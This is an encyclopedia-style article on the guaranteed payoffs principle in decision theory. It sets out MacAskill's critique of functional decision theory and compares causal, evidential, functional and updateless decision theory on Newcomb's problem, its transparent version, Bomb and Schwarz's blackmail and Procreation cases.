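# The guaranteed payoffs principle in decision theory

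## What the principle says and where it comes from

The guaranteed payoffs principle is the rule that a rational agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each available act would bring must choose the act with the best outcome. The philosopher William MacAskill named the rule in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, an essay published on the web forum LessWrong on 13 September 2019. The essay criticizes functional decision theory, a theory of choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had set out two years before. In some unusual problems, that theory recommends an act that the agent knows to be worse than another available act, and MacAskill counted this among its fatal faults. Some of the theory's defenders accept that it recommends such acts but deny that this is a fault.

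### Acts, states and outcomes

Decision theorists usually lay out a choice as the statistician Leonard Savage did in 1954. Acts are the things the agent can do. A state of nature is a description of everything that matters to the outcome except the agent's act. An act and a state together determine an outcome, and a number called utility measures how desirable the agent finds it. Utilities may reflect concern for other people as easily as a wish for money.

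Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, gives the example of someone with an appointment to keep. Walking will make them a little late. The bus will get them there early if the traffic is light and very late if it is heavy. Bradley assigns these utilities:

| | Heavy traffic | Light traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | −2 | 1 |
| Walk | −1 | −1 |

If the two kinds of traffic are equally likely, the bus is worth −0.5 on average and walking is worth −1, so the agent should take the bus. This average, which weights each outcome's utility by its probability, is the act's expected utility. Orthodox decision theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility. If the probability of heavy traffic is above two thirds, that act is walking. Economists call this choice under risk when the agent knows the probabilities, and choice under uncertainty when the agent has to judge them.

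Choice under certainty is simpler. An agent who is sure that the roads are jammed can ignore the right-hand column, compare −2 with −1, and walk.

The states in such tables must be independent of the acts, a restriction that bears directly on the dispute over the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who doesn't study because they reason that the effort is wasted whether they are going to pass or fail. The student has treated passing as a fixed state of the world when studying makes it more likely. Savage asked that states be causally independent of the act. Decision theorists disagree about whether causal independence is enough when somebody has predicted the act and arranged the world accordingly.

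### The two conditions

MacAskill's principle applies when the agent is certain which state of nature *s* obtains and certain of the utility *u*(*a*, *s*) of every available act *a* in that state. In those conditions, MacAskill writes, "the decision-maker should choose the action that maximises utility". If two acts tie for the highest utility, the agent may choose either.

Certainty about the state puts the agent in a single column of the table. Certainty about the payoffs means knowing every number in that column, including the numbers for acts the agent will turn down, since a known payoff of −1 for walking is no guide until there is something to compare it with. It is possible to have either kind of certainty without the other. A traveller may know the whole table by heart and have no idea what the traffic is like. Another may be certain of the jam, and of how late each route would make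 them, and still not know how much they would mind missing the appointment. The principle has nothing to offer either of them. (What it takes to be certain of an empirical fact at all is a further matter, and a contested one.)

MacAskill holds that no theory of expected utility is needed to justify the rule. Each act has one known payoff, so there is nothing to average. The sizes of the utilities don't matter either, because the order of the acts from worst to best settles the choice. Under risk the sizes do matter, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows with an example. One gamble has equal chances of utilities 2 and 4, and another has equal chances of 0 and 5. Their averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first is preferred. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but it raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second is now preferred.

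The main rival theories of choice all require the agent to maximize expected utility, but they differ over which probabilities to use. The guaranteed payoffs principle has force as an objection because it needs no such calculation and so seems to be a neutral test of these theories. MacAskill proposes it as a constraint on any plausible decision theory. Abram Demski, who defends functional decision theory, disputed the principle's neutrality in a comment on MacAskill's essay. In his view, the probabilities that hold before the agent sees anything still matter after the agent has become certain, and a functional decision theorist could accept only a version of the principle that took them into account.

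In 2014, Bradley stated as a generally accepted point that an agent who knows the true state of the world should pick the option they consider best. MacAskill named this rule in 2019 and used it to test a theory that violates it.

Like the rest of normative decision theory, the principle is about what it is rational to do, not what people actually do. Someone who panics and grabs the worse of two options whose outcomes they know is not a counterexample. An argument against the principle has to show that an agent who knows exactly what each option would bring could have good reason to take the worse one.

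### Newcomb's problem, with the box closed and open

The cases that divide the theories descend from a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which Nozick (1969) brought to philosophers' attention in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows all this.

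| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more. Yet one-boxers nearly always leave rich, while two-boxers rarely do. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) suppose a predictor who is right 99% of the time, so one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. The guaranteed payoffs principle does not settle this version of the puzzle, because the agent cannot see into the opaque box and so does not know which column applies.

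In the transparent Newcomb problem, however, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from a 2006 book by Gary Drescher, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. The predictor put in the million if and only if it predicted that the agent, on seeing two full boxes, would leave the $1,000 behind. If the agent sees two full boxes, taking both yields $1,001,000 and taking only the million yields $1,000,000. For an agent who cares only about the money and is certain of what they see, the principle applies and requires two-boxing.

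The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz made much the same point a year before MacAskill. Schwarz had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, and published the main criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Schwarz argued that two-boxing is rational when the boxes are transparent, because it is guaranteed to bring $1,000 more than one-boxing, and called the contrary advice "insane". But Schwarz conceded that this was not much of an objection, since neither side could prove its judgement from neutral premises. MacAskill's principle can be read as an attempt to supply such a premise.

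### Bomb

In Newcomb's problem, a million dollars makes up for leaving $1,000 behind. MacAskill devised a case called Bomb in which nothing makes up for the loss. People still argue from it. For example, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post from July 2026, uses Bomb as its opening example.

The agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and taking Left will set it off and burn the agent slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of the agent to predict which box the agent would take. The predictor would put a bomb in Left if it predicted Right, and would leave Left empty if it predicted Left. It errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. The predictor also left a note saying that it predicted Right and so put a bomb in Left.

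| | Forecast: Right (bomb in Left) | Forecast: Left (no bomb) |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Burn to death | Live, pay nothing |
| Take Right | Live, pay $100 | Live, pay $100 |

The open box and the note place the agent in the first column. MacAskill then rules out other reasons for taking Left. The agent has a happy life, so death would be a loss. The agent is also the last person in the universe, will never meet anyone else, and will never again face a choice that somebody has predicted, so taking Left cannot protect a reputation or influence a future predictor. If the agent is also certain of what each box would bring, the principle requires taking Right.

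A commenter on MacAskill's essay noticed that the original wording doesn't specify whether the simulated agent saw a bomb in Left. If it saw none, it would naturally have taken Left, and the predictor would have put no bomb there. An agent who does find a bomb in Left must then be facing one of the predictor's rare errors, and taking Right is sensible on all the theories at issue. The theories disagree only if the simulated agent saw a bomb in Left, as the real one does. A later retelling in *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* removes the ambiguity by having the predictor forecast both what the agent would do on learning that there was a bomb and what the agent would do on learning that there was none. The verdicts below assume that the forecast concerned an agent who sees the bomb.

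### What four decision theories recommend

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act that would cause the best expected outcome, holding fixed whatever the act does not affect. The predictor is dead, and neither choice can move the bomb. Taking Left would cause a painful death and taking Right would cost $100, so CDT recommends Right.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected utility conditional on doing it. Yudkowsky and Soares paraphrase this as asking which act would be the best news to hear one had taken. In the original Newcomb problem, the best news is that one took a single box, since that is strong evidence that it contains a million dollars. In Bomb, the agent has already seen what the predictor did, so the choice provides no further evidence about it. News that one took Left would mean that one is about to burn, so EDT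 also recommends Right.

Functional decision theory (FDT) treats the agent's decision procedure as a mathematical function that takes in beliefs and goals and outputs an act. Under FDT, the agent should choose the output that would be best if everything depending on that output changed with it. In Bomb, the predictor's simulation depends on the same function as the agent's own choice. If the function had output "Left", the simulated agent would also have taken Left, the predictor would have planted no bomb, and the agent would have kept the $100. FDT therefore recommends Left, even though the agent can see the bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares are making a claim about which alternatives an agent should imagine when weighing a choice, and do not suppose that any signal travels back in time.

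Wei Dai proposed what later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which the *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009. UDT evaluates policies, which are rules that assign an act to each thing the agent might observe. The agent should follow the policy with the highest expected utility by the prior, the probabilities that describe the problem before the agent has observed anything. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister (2011) describes working out the best policy without any input, then looking up what it prescribes for the input that arrives. A policy of taking Left even when the agent sees a bomb leads to death about once in a trillion trillion cases and saves $100 in nearly all the rest. UDT recommends Left unless dying is more than about a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100.

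Demski regards FDT as something of an umbrella term, and UDT as the more concrete illustration of the idea behind it. The two agree in all three problems:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent problem, both boxes full | Bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Right |
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Right |
| FDT | One box | One box | Left |
| UDT | One box | One box | Left |

In Newcomb's problem, EDT agrees with FDT and UDT while the box is closed, and with CDT once it is open. A committed one-boxer can therefore accept guaranteed payoffs, so the dispute over the principle is not just the dispute over Newcomb's problem. The parties also agree that FDT implies taking the Left box in Bomb. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, a reply from November 2021, grants this and maintains that Left is the right choice.

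## The case for the principle, and why causal and evidential decision theory obey it

Defenders of the guaranteed payoffs principle start from the idea that probabilities matter to a choice only because the chooser is uncertain. The traveller choosing between the bus and a walk needs them only because they don't know what the traffic is like. While light traffic is still possible, the chance of arriving early counts in favour of the bus. If the traveller still counted that chance after learning that the roads are jammed, they would be counting a benefit they know they won't get.

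The blogger Bentham's Bulldog applies this reasoning to Bomb in the June 2026 essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. The agent can see the bomb and is certain what taking Left would do. Agents inclined to take Left hardly ever find a bomb there, but that makes no difference to an agent who has found one.

The essay adds a case of its own. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time simulates a sleeper and forecasts whether, thirty years after waking, the sleeper would painfully cut off their own leg for no benefit. The predictor wakes the sleeper only if the forecast is yes. Waking up is very good for the sleeper, so FDT implies that a sleeper who has woken should cut off the leg thirty years later. Bentham's Bulldog objects that the chance of being awake is by then already 100%, so the amputation cannot raise it. Some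 functional decision theorists have complained that "for no benefit" is a loaded phrase, since people whose decision algorithm is disposed to make the cut are better off. The reply is that the act itself will bring no benefit, and the agent knows this before cutting.

This argument assumes both that probabilities stand in for missing knowledge and that the agent should judge an act by how things would go from here, given what they now know. Schwarz relies on the second claim in *On Functional Decision Theory* when discussing someone who is already being blackmailed: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." A functional decision theorist can accept the first claim and reject the second. Evidential decision theory leads to the same verdict even though it recommends taking one box in the original Newcomb problem, so the second claim is not just causal decision theory under another name.

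### Causal decision theory

Let *P*(*s*) be the agent's probability, at the time of choosing, that state *s* obtains, and let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the utility of act *a* in that state. CDT ranks acts by their causal expected utility, which is a sum over all the states:

causal value of *a* = Σ *P*(*s*) · *u*(*a*, *s*)

MacAskill's formula in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* is slightly more general. It uses a "causal probability function" instead of *P*(*s*), which philosophers usually interpret as the probability that *s* would come about if the agent did *a*. The two probabilities are the same if the act has no influence on the state.

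Now suppose the agent is certain that state *k* obtains. Then *P*(*k*) = 1, and every other state has probability 0. Each of the other terms in the sum is 0 times some utility, which is 0. The only term left is 1 · *u*(*a*, *k*), so the causal value of each act is simply its utility in *k*. The act with the highest causal value is therefore the act with the highest utility in *k*, and that is the act the principle requires. (The utilities have to be finite, because 0 times infinity has no definite value.)

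The proof requires states to be causally independent of acts. Without that requirement, a student who was certain of passing an exam could use the principle to justify not studying, even if they would fail without studying.

In Newcomb's problem, let *p* be the agent's probability that the million is in its box. One-boxing has a causal value of $1,000,000 · *p*. Two-boxing has a causal value of $1,001,000 · *p* + $1,000 · (1 − *p*), which comes to exactly $1,000 more whatever *p* is. For CDT, opening the box and finding the million just sets *p* to 1:

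- Take both boxes: 1 × $1,001,000 + 0 × $1,000 = $1,001,000
- Take only the million: 1 × $1,000,000 + 0 × $0 = $1,000,000

### Evidential decision theory

EDT uses the same utilities but weights them by the probability of each state conditional on the act:

evidential value of *a* = Σ *P*(*s* | *a*) · *u*(*a*, *s*)

The conditional probability *P*(*s* | *a*) is the probability that *s* and *a* are both true, divided by the probability of *a*. EDT uses this probability to evaluate acts, so an act can count as evidence about things it doesn't cause. If the box is closed and the predictor is right 99% of the time, the probability that the box is full is 0.99 conditional on one-boxing and 0.01 conditional on two-boxing.

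Suppose again that *P*(*k*) = 1, and that the agent gives act *a* some positive probability, however small. The probability that *a* is true and *k* is false can't be greater than the probability that *k* is false, which is 0, so *P*(*a* and *k*) = *P*(*a*). Dividing both sides by *P*(*a*) gives *P*(*k* | *a*) = 1. Every other state has a conditional probability of 0, so the sum reduces to *u*(*a*, *k*), and EDT picks the act with the highest utility in *k*, just as CDT does.

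An act cannot be evidence against something the agent is already certain of. An agent who sees two full boxes and considers taking both concludes that the predictor has made one of its rare mistakes, not that the million is missing. The probability that the million is there stays at 1 on either choice, so the evidential value is $1,001,000 for taking both boxes and $1,000,000 for taking one.

Yudkowsky and Soares get the same figures from formulas that include what the agent has observed. In their notation, EDT maximizes E(*V* | Obs = *x*, Act = *a*), the expected utility given the observation *x* and the act *a*. CDT maximizes E(*V* | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*). The "do" operator, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets the act to *a* and changes only what the act causes. The formulas treat the act differently, but both take the observation as given, so they assign each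 act the same value when *x* is a full box.

The proofs also apply to any other theory that ranks acts by a weighted average of their utilities across states and puts all the weight on *k* when the agent is certain of *k*. Such a theory obeys the principle, whatever it recommends when the box is closed. An expected utility theory can break the principle only by giving weight to a state that the agent knows does not obtain. FDT does this in Bomb when it counts in favor of the Left box the $100 saved in cases where there is no bomb.

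Yudkowsky and Soares stress that obeying the principle usually costs an agent the million. A competent predictor can follow the reasoning above, so it will foresee that followers of CDT and EDT would take both boxes, and it will leave the million out. These agents will therefore nearly always find an empty box. Taking both boxes is still the better choice whether that box is full or empty. When it is empty, taking both pays $1,000 and the alternative pays nothing.

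### Acts of probability zero

The proof for EDT divides by the probability of the act, so it doesn't cover an act that the agent is certain they will not do. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of EDT, the agent doesn't consider such acts. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with noticing in 1977 that an evidential decision theorist with extreme enough beliefs about their own behaviour can therefore end up doing anything, regardless of what they know about the world.

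An agent choosing between $1 and $100 who is certain of taking the $1 cannot condition on taking the $100, so they have only one act to evaluate and take the $1. On this version of EDT, they violate the principle, which requires taking the $100 because they know what state they are in and what each act would pay. Similarly, an agent facing two full boxes who is already certain of leaving the $1,000 behind will leave it. CDT has no such exception, because the agent supposes each act by intervention, which they can do even if they are certain they won't take it.

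The usual defence of EDT is that nobody should be completely certain of what they are about to do. There is always some chance that a cosmic ray will strike the agent's brain and make them take the other note. The proof works even if the probability of taking the $100 is minute, provided that the ray doesn't affect the payoffs.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a case in which it does make a difference. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make the agent do the opposite of what they would otherwise have done, and an agent who learns that this has happened must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. The payoffs are then:

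| | No cosmic ray | Cosmic ray |
|---|---|---|
| Take $1 | $1 | −$999 |
| Take $100 | $100 | −$900 |

Suppose the agent believes that they almost always take the $1, and that they take the $100 only when a ray has struck. They then expect to lose $900 conditional on taking the $100, and to gain about $1 conditional on taking the $1. EDT recommends taking the $1, and their belief about themselves turns out to be correct.

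This result is embarrassing for EDT. The agent violates dominance, since taking the $100 is $99 better in both columns. But they don't violate guaranteed payoffs, because they aren't certain whether a ray has struck and so don't know which column they are in.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz doubts that EDT has even the original exception. Schwarz suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares must be assuming that an act of probability zero has no defined expected utility, and that any defined expected utility beats an undefined one. Schwarz points out that many writers, from Kolmogorov to Hájek, have argued against the first assumption, and sees no reason to find the second plausible.

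The writers Schwarz has in mind allow conditional probabilities to be defined even when the condition has probability zero. An agent who is certain they won't take the $100 can then still suppose that they do. EDT can value that option at $100, because supposing that one takes a banknote is no reason to doubt that the note is there. But this doesn't prove that EDT obeys the principle in every case. An agent might be certain both that the box is full and that they will leave the $1,000 behind. When they suppose that they take both boxes, they have to give up the second certainty, and the mathematics allows them to give up the first as well. EDT is sure to obey the principle here only if the agent would remain certain, under that supposition, that the box is full.

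### Schwarz's cases

In Bomb, an agent who takes Left burns only because the predictor has made an extremely rare mistake, so a defender of FDT can treat the death as extraordinarily bad luck. The objection would be harder to dismiss if an agent following FDT knowingly made things worse for themselves when nobody had made a mistake. Schwarz's post and the discussion beneath it contain cases of both kinds.

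The blackmail case in *On Functional Decision Theory* resembles Bomb. You have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if exposed, and you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. You are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing wouldn't deter anyone. Schwarz thinks that you should obviously pay, but that under FDT you should refuse, because people who would refuse are unlikely to be blackmailed.

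A commenter correctly objected in 2022 that this depends on how fallible the blackmailer is. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Someone disposed to refuse loses the million whenever the blackmailer threatens them by mistake, while someone disposed to pay loses $1 almost every time. Refusing is therefore the better disposition only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one in a million people who would refuse. Schwarz accepted that FDT sometimes recommends paying, but pointed out that it still recommends ruin if the blackmailer is reliable enough. The principle requires paying however reliable the blackmailer is.

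The Procreation case has no predictor. You are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make your life miserable. You also have reason to believe that your father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against procreating, there is a significant probability that you would not exist, and you would much rather exist miserably than not at all. Schwarz concludes that FDT recommends procreating.

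Suppose a happy life without children is worth 100, a miserable life with them 90, and never existing 0. Suppose also that the probability that your father followed FDT in the same situation is one half. If FDT recommends procreating, you exist and are miserable, which is worth 90. If it recommends against procreating, you have an even chance of living happily or never having existed, which is worth 50 on average. So FDT recommends procreating. But you already know that you exist, so procreating is certain to give you 90 and not procreating is certain to give you 100. The principle therefore requires you not to procreate.

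No one in this story has made a mistake. Your father had a child, as a follower of FDT would have done, and Schwarz notes that this is slight evidence that he followed FDT.

Procreation also differs from the blackmail case in how your disposition affects other people's choices. A known refuser receives fewer threats, and Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to consider such effects, as an engineer would when designing an agent to do well over its lifetime. But your disposition had no effect on your father, who made his choice before you were born, so an engineer who cared only about how your life went would make you decline to procreate. FDT counts your father's choice because it evaluates what would be true if FDT gave a certain recommendation to everyone who has ever followed it.

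One commenter argued in 2019 that the case leads to a regress. If your father procreated for the same reason as you, he must have been worried about his own father's choice, and so on back to some first ancestor who had no such worry. That ancestor would have chosen not to procreate, and so would have had no descendants. Another commenter argued that your father's existence didn't depend on his choice in the way yours does, so the two of you can't have faced the same problem. Schwarz replied to both that the case only requires you to have some reason to believe your father was in the same position, not certainty, and that you can have such a reason even if the belief is false. That seems enough to answer the regress. It is harder to establish whether FDT would treat the two decisions as linked, and Schwarz invited correction from anyone who could apply the theory properly.

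Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, objects instead that Procreation is unfair to FDT. Critics had suggested that the unhappy parents could have done better by following CDT, and Heighn answers that the parents' options were only to procreate or not, so following CDT wasn't one of them. A comment on Schwarz's post explains the supposed unfairness by saying that an agent who follows CDT chooses between a good life and a bad one, whereas an agent who follows FDT chooses between a bad life and no life. This is a reasonable complaint about comparing the two kinds of agent, but it doesn't count against the principle, which compares the acts available to a single agent who already exists, and for whom no life is no longer a possible outcome.

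Other people accept the verdict. A commenter on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* says that winning agents procreate in this case, just as they take one box in every version of Newcomb's problem.

A more everyday example came up in the comments on Schwarz's post in 2020, and Schwarz tidied it up. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20. On Friday, she asks for $9 back. She can't take the money or harm him if he refuses. But she convinces him that, before paying him, she worked out that FDT would tell him to return the $9, and this amused her so much that she paid him $20. Otherwise, she would have paid him only $10.

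If FDT tells Fred to return the $9, he ends up with $11. If it tells him to keep it, then in the sense relevant to FDT he was probably paid only $10. So FDT tells him to give back $9 of the $20 already in his pocket, as Alice predicted it would. The principle tells him to keep the money.

The case has the same structure as the transparent Newcomb problem, with $11 in place of the million and $9 in place of the $1,000. The commenter who proposed it suspected that one-boxing sounds right in the original only because the gift is so large and taking both boxes seems greedy. With small sums and wages already paid, the intuition in favour of FDT is much weaker. A defender of FDT can still point out that people like Fred end up $1 richer from dealing with Alice than people who would keep the money. But they are richer because of the Monday payment, which Fred has already received by Friday.

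Schwarz also explains why refusing blackmail can look rational to someone who accepts the principle. An agent may care about things other than money and reputation. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission gets more utility from refusing, so the principle requires them to refuse. A predictor who knows this will not blackmail them. Schwarz would rather build an agent that follows CDT and has some pride or concern for others than one that follows FDT.

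### Does functional decision theory get more utility?

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that its followers tend to get more utility. Schwarz and Bentham's Bulldog reply that this depends on which agents one compares. Among people already facing two full boxes, a blackmailer, or a bomb, those who obey the principle do better. If one also counts how likely different people are to end up in each situation, followers of FDT often do better. Schwarz prefers to compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the problems came about, but admits having no proof that this is the right test.

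Even with the wider comparison, the outcome depends on which predictors are around. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes a variation called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes are the same, but the opaque box contains the million only if the demon predicted that you would take both boxes in the *original* Newcomb problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge, but those committed to one-boxing in the original problem get $1,000, while two-boxers get $1,001,000.

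Yudkowsky and Soares would call this unfair, because they compare theories only on problems in which the outcome depends on what the agent does in the problem at hand. Schwarz sees no difference in fairness, since each demon pays a million to people it believes have a certain disposition. There does seem to be some difference, because the original predictor forecasts the choice the agent is about to make, while the demon in the Revenge forecasts a different one. A commenter on Schwarz's post pointed out that people constantly judge character to decide whether to trust one another, which works much like the original problem, whereas demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. That is a good reason to want to be a one-boxer in the actual world, but it doesn't show that an agent looking at two full boxes has a reason to leave $1,000 behind.

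### The June 2026 essay and a reply

Most of Bentham's Bulldog's essay argues that FDT isn't a theory, because its advice depends on facts that don't exist. An agent following FDT has to imagine that a mathematical function gives an output different from its actual one, and then work out which other functions would change with it. The essay argues that if the predictor's program is similar but not identical to the agent's, there is no fact about whether its output would change too. Schwarz had raised related worries in 2018. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false statement, so if FDT had recommended differently, the box would have been both full and empty.

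The essay's two complaints about FDT, that it has no content and that it recommends burning to death in Bomb, are compatible if the predictor in Bomb simulates the agent exactly. The essay allows that FDT might give definite advice in that case. Otherwise, it is strange to say that a theory with no content recommends burning to death.

Bentham's Bulldog also considers a defence that has come up repeatedly in conversation with functional decision theorists. The defence is that, for all you know, you are the simulation and not the real person, in which case your choice does affect what the predictor puts in the boxes. Bentham's Bulldog replies that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and you know that you are. He adds that a self-interested simulation would have no reason to care how much money the real person gets. Even if the defence worked, it wouldn't refute the principle,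 because an agent who might be a simulation isn't certain what their act would bring, and the principle applies only to agents who have that certainty.

The most developed reply to critics of this kind is Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, which names Bentham's Bulldog along with MacAskill and Schwarz. Schmied begins with a claim all parties accept, that if you could bind yourself in advance to refuse a blackmailer who predicts your behaviour, you should, because the blackmailer would then leave you alone. There are many such situations and you can't foresee them all, so Schmied argues that you should bind yourself now, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Schmied calls this "the great commitment" and argues that someone who has made it will act exactly as FDT recommends.

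In Schmied's version of Bomb, the Right box holds a glitter bomb that would take hours to clean up, and the agent has made the great commitment. They see a live bomb in Left and consider what they would have committed to beforehand. The answer is Left, as it is under UDT, because avoiding the cleanup was worth a tiny risk of burning to death. They weep, reach for the Right box, find that they can't betray their past self, and take Left.

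This makes the behaviour easier to understand, but accepting it means conceding the critics' point. Schmied suggests that decision theory studies which choices are rational, while the study of commitment is about how to "force our future selves to be irrational". On that description, taking Left is irrational, and the guaranteed payoffs principle is correct as a principle of rational choice.

Schwarz had already reached a similar position. An ideally rational agent who knew that Newcomb's problem was coming, and who could bind themselves in advance, would bind themselves to take one box. When the time came, they would be carrying out that plan like an automaton, not deciding to take one box. They would have no choice left to make, so their action wouldn't violate a principle about how to choose.

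Some of FDT's sympathizers think the concession is too large. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Schmied's post thought winning the argument over what "rational" means mattered more than making the theory's recommendations palatable, and saw no need to concede before ruling out a more elegant account of rationality. Schmied doesn't fully believe in the compromise either. Schmied writes in a note to the post that the framing ultimately fails because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions it was meant to sidestep, and that the original LessWrong view is much closer to the truth.

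## The case against the principle, and why functional and updateless decision theory break it

Opponents of the guaranteed payoffs principle point out that how you would respond to an observation can affect what happens even if you never make that observation. For example, a predictor may decide whether to fill two boxes based on what you would do if you saw them both full. The best response to two full boxes may therefore differ from the response that pays most once you see them. Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) both include this effect in expected utility, so both violate the principle.

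### What an agent does with an observation

An agent who follows CDT or EDT conditions on what they observe. FDT has no such step. Yudkowsky and Soares instead make the observation one of the inputs to the agent's decision function. Their rule is:

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the act *a* that maximizes E(*V* | do("FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*)" = *a*))

Here *x* is what the agent has observed, *P* is the agent's probabilities, *G* is a graph of what depends on what, and E(*V*) is expected utility. The expression in quotation marks is a variable in the agent's model of the world that stands for whatever the agent's own procedure returns given these inputs. The "do" operator sets that variable to *a* and changes everything that depends on it.

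CDT's formula applies the do operator to the agent's physical act and conditions on the observation. FDT's formula applies it to the output of the agent's decision procedure, and the observation appears only in the name of that variable, as the procedure's input. An FDT agent who sees a full box therefore works out what would happen if the procedure returned "take both" for the input "full box". The formula doesn't require the box to be full in that hypothetical world.

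The graph has to show what would change along with the output. Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence" for the relation between a function and the behaviour of any physical systems that compute it. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, even though neither affects the other. Similarly, a predictor's accurate model of an agent computes the same thing as the agent. If the model has flaws, the dependence is weaker but still there.

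Two things can be correlated without one subjunctively depending on the other. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine calculators in Paris and Tokyo that happen to be the same shade of pink. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. But a scribe who writes down whatever the Paris calculator shows would have written something else if the output had been different. They count this ordinary causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence.

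*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) illustrates the idea with a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins in separate rooms. Each twin does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A twin who follows FDT cooperates, reasoning that the other is running (nearly) the same algorithm, so either both will cooperate or both will defect.

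The same paper admits that a full statement of FDT needs an account of logical counterfactuals (claims about what would follow if something logically impossible were true) and an account of when two algorithms count as similar, and that nobody has supplied either. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't know how an agent could learn the graph from observation and experiment, and their formula takes it as given. In Bomb and the transparent Newcomb problem, they and their allies infer the graph from the story because it includes a predictor who models the agent.

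### Choosing a policy by the prior

UDT reaches the same verdicts by a route that is easier to write down. McAllister gives Wei Dai's later version, UDT1.1, as a search for the policy *f* with the highest value of:

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) · *U*(*E*)

The sum runs over every complete history *E* that the agent thinks possible. *U*(*E*) is the utility of that history, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability that it would come about if the agent followed *f*. The sum doesn't include the input that the agent later looks up in the best policy, so that input can't rule out any of the histories.

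In the original version, UDT1, the agent evaluated each possible response to the actual input separately, also without conditioning on that input. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on LessWrong, where Dai proposed the theory, illustrates the problem. Someone flips a coin, shows the agent the result and asks it to choose $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have said if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two answers differ. A UDT1 agent that expects its counterpart to say "$10" will say "$10" too. A UDT1.1 agent chooses both answers together and gets $20. Both versions can break the guaranteed payoffs principle, because neither conditions on the observation. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer FDT to choose whole policies, though this makes no difference in the problems they discuss.

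An agent who never conditions on anything can still act as if it had learned, because its policy can prescribe different acts for different observations. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai describes an agent who has to state the probability that the next ball from an urn will be red. The urn starts with five red and five white balls. The best policy is to give the proportion of red balls remaining, so after one red ball is drawn the agent says 4/9, just as an agent who had updated would.

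UDT agrees with ordinary updating whenever two conditions hold. The policy must not influence which observation the agent makes, and what happens after an observation must depend only on the act the policy prescribes for it. The expected utility of a policy is then a sum with one term per observation, so the agent maximizes the total by choosing the best act for each observation separately. A traveller's plan for heavy traffic doesn't affect the traffic, so a traveller who follows UDT and sees a jam will walk, as the principle requires. UDT can break the principle only when one of these conditions fails, because the response to an observation affects either how likely the agent is to make that observation or what happens to an agent who observes something else.

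### The transparent Newcomb problem

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing two full boxes. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and that an agent who finds the large box empty takes the $1,000. The two possible responses to full boxes then have these results:

| Response to two full boxes | Forecast right (99%) | Forecast wrong (1%) | Expected payoff |
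|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the million | Large box full: $1,000,000 | Large box empty: $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both boxes | Large box empty: $1,000 | Large box full: $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

The sum for the first row is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, and the sum for the second is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. FDT and UDT therefore recommend taking only the million.

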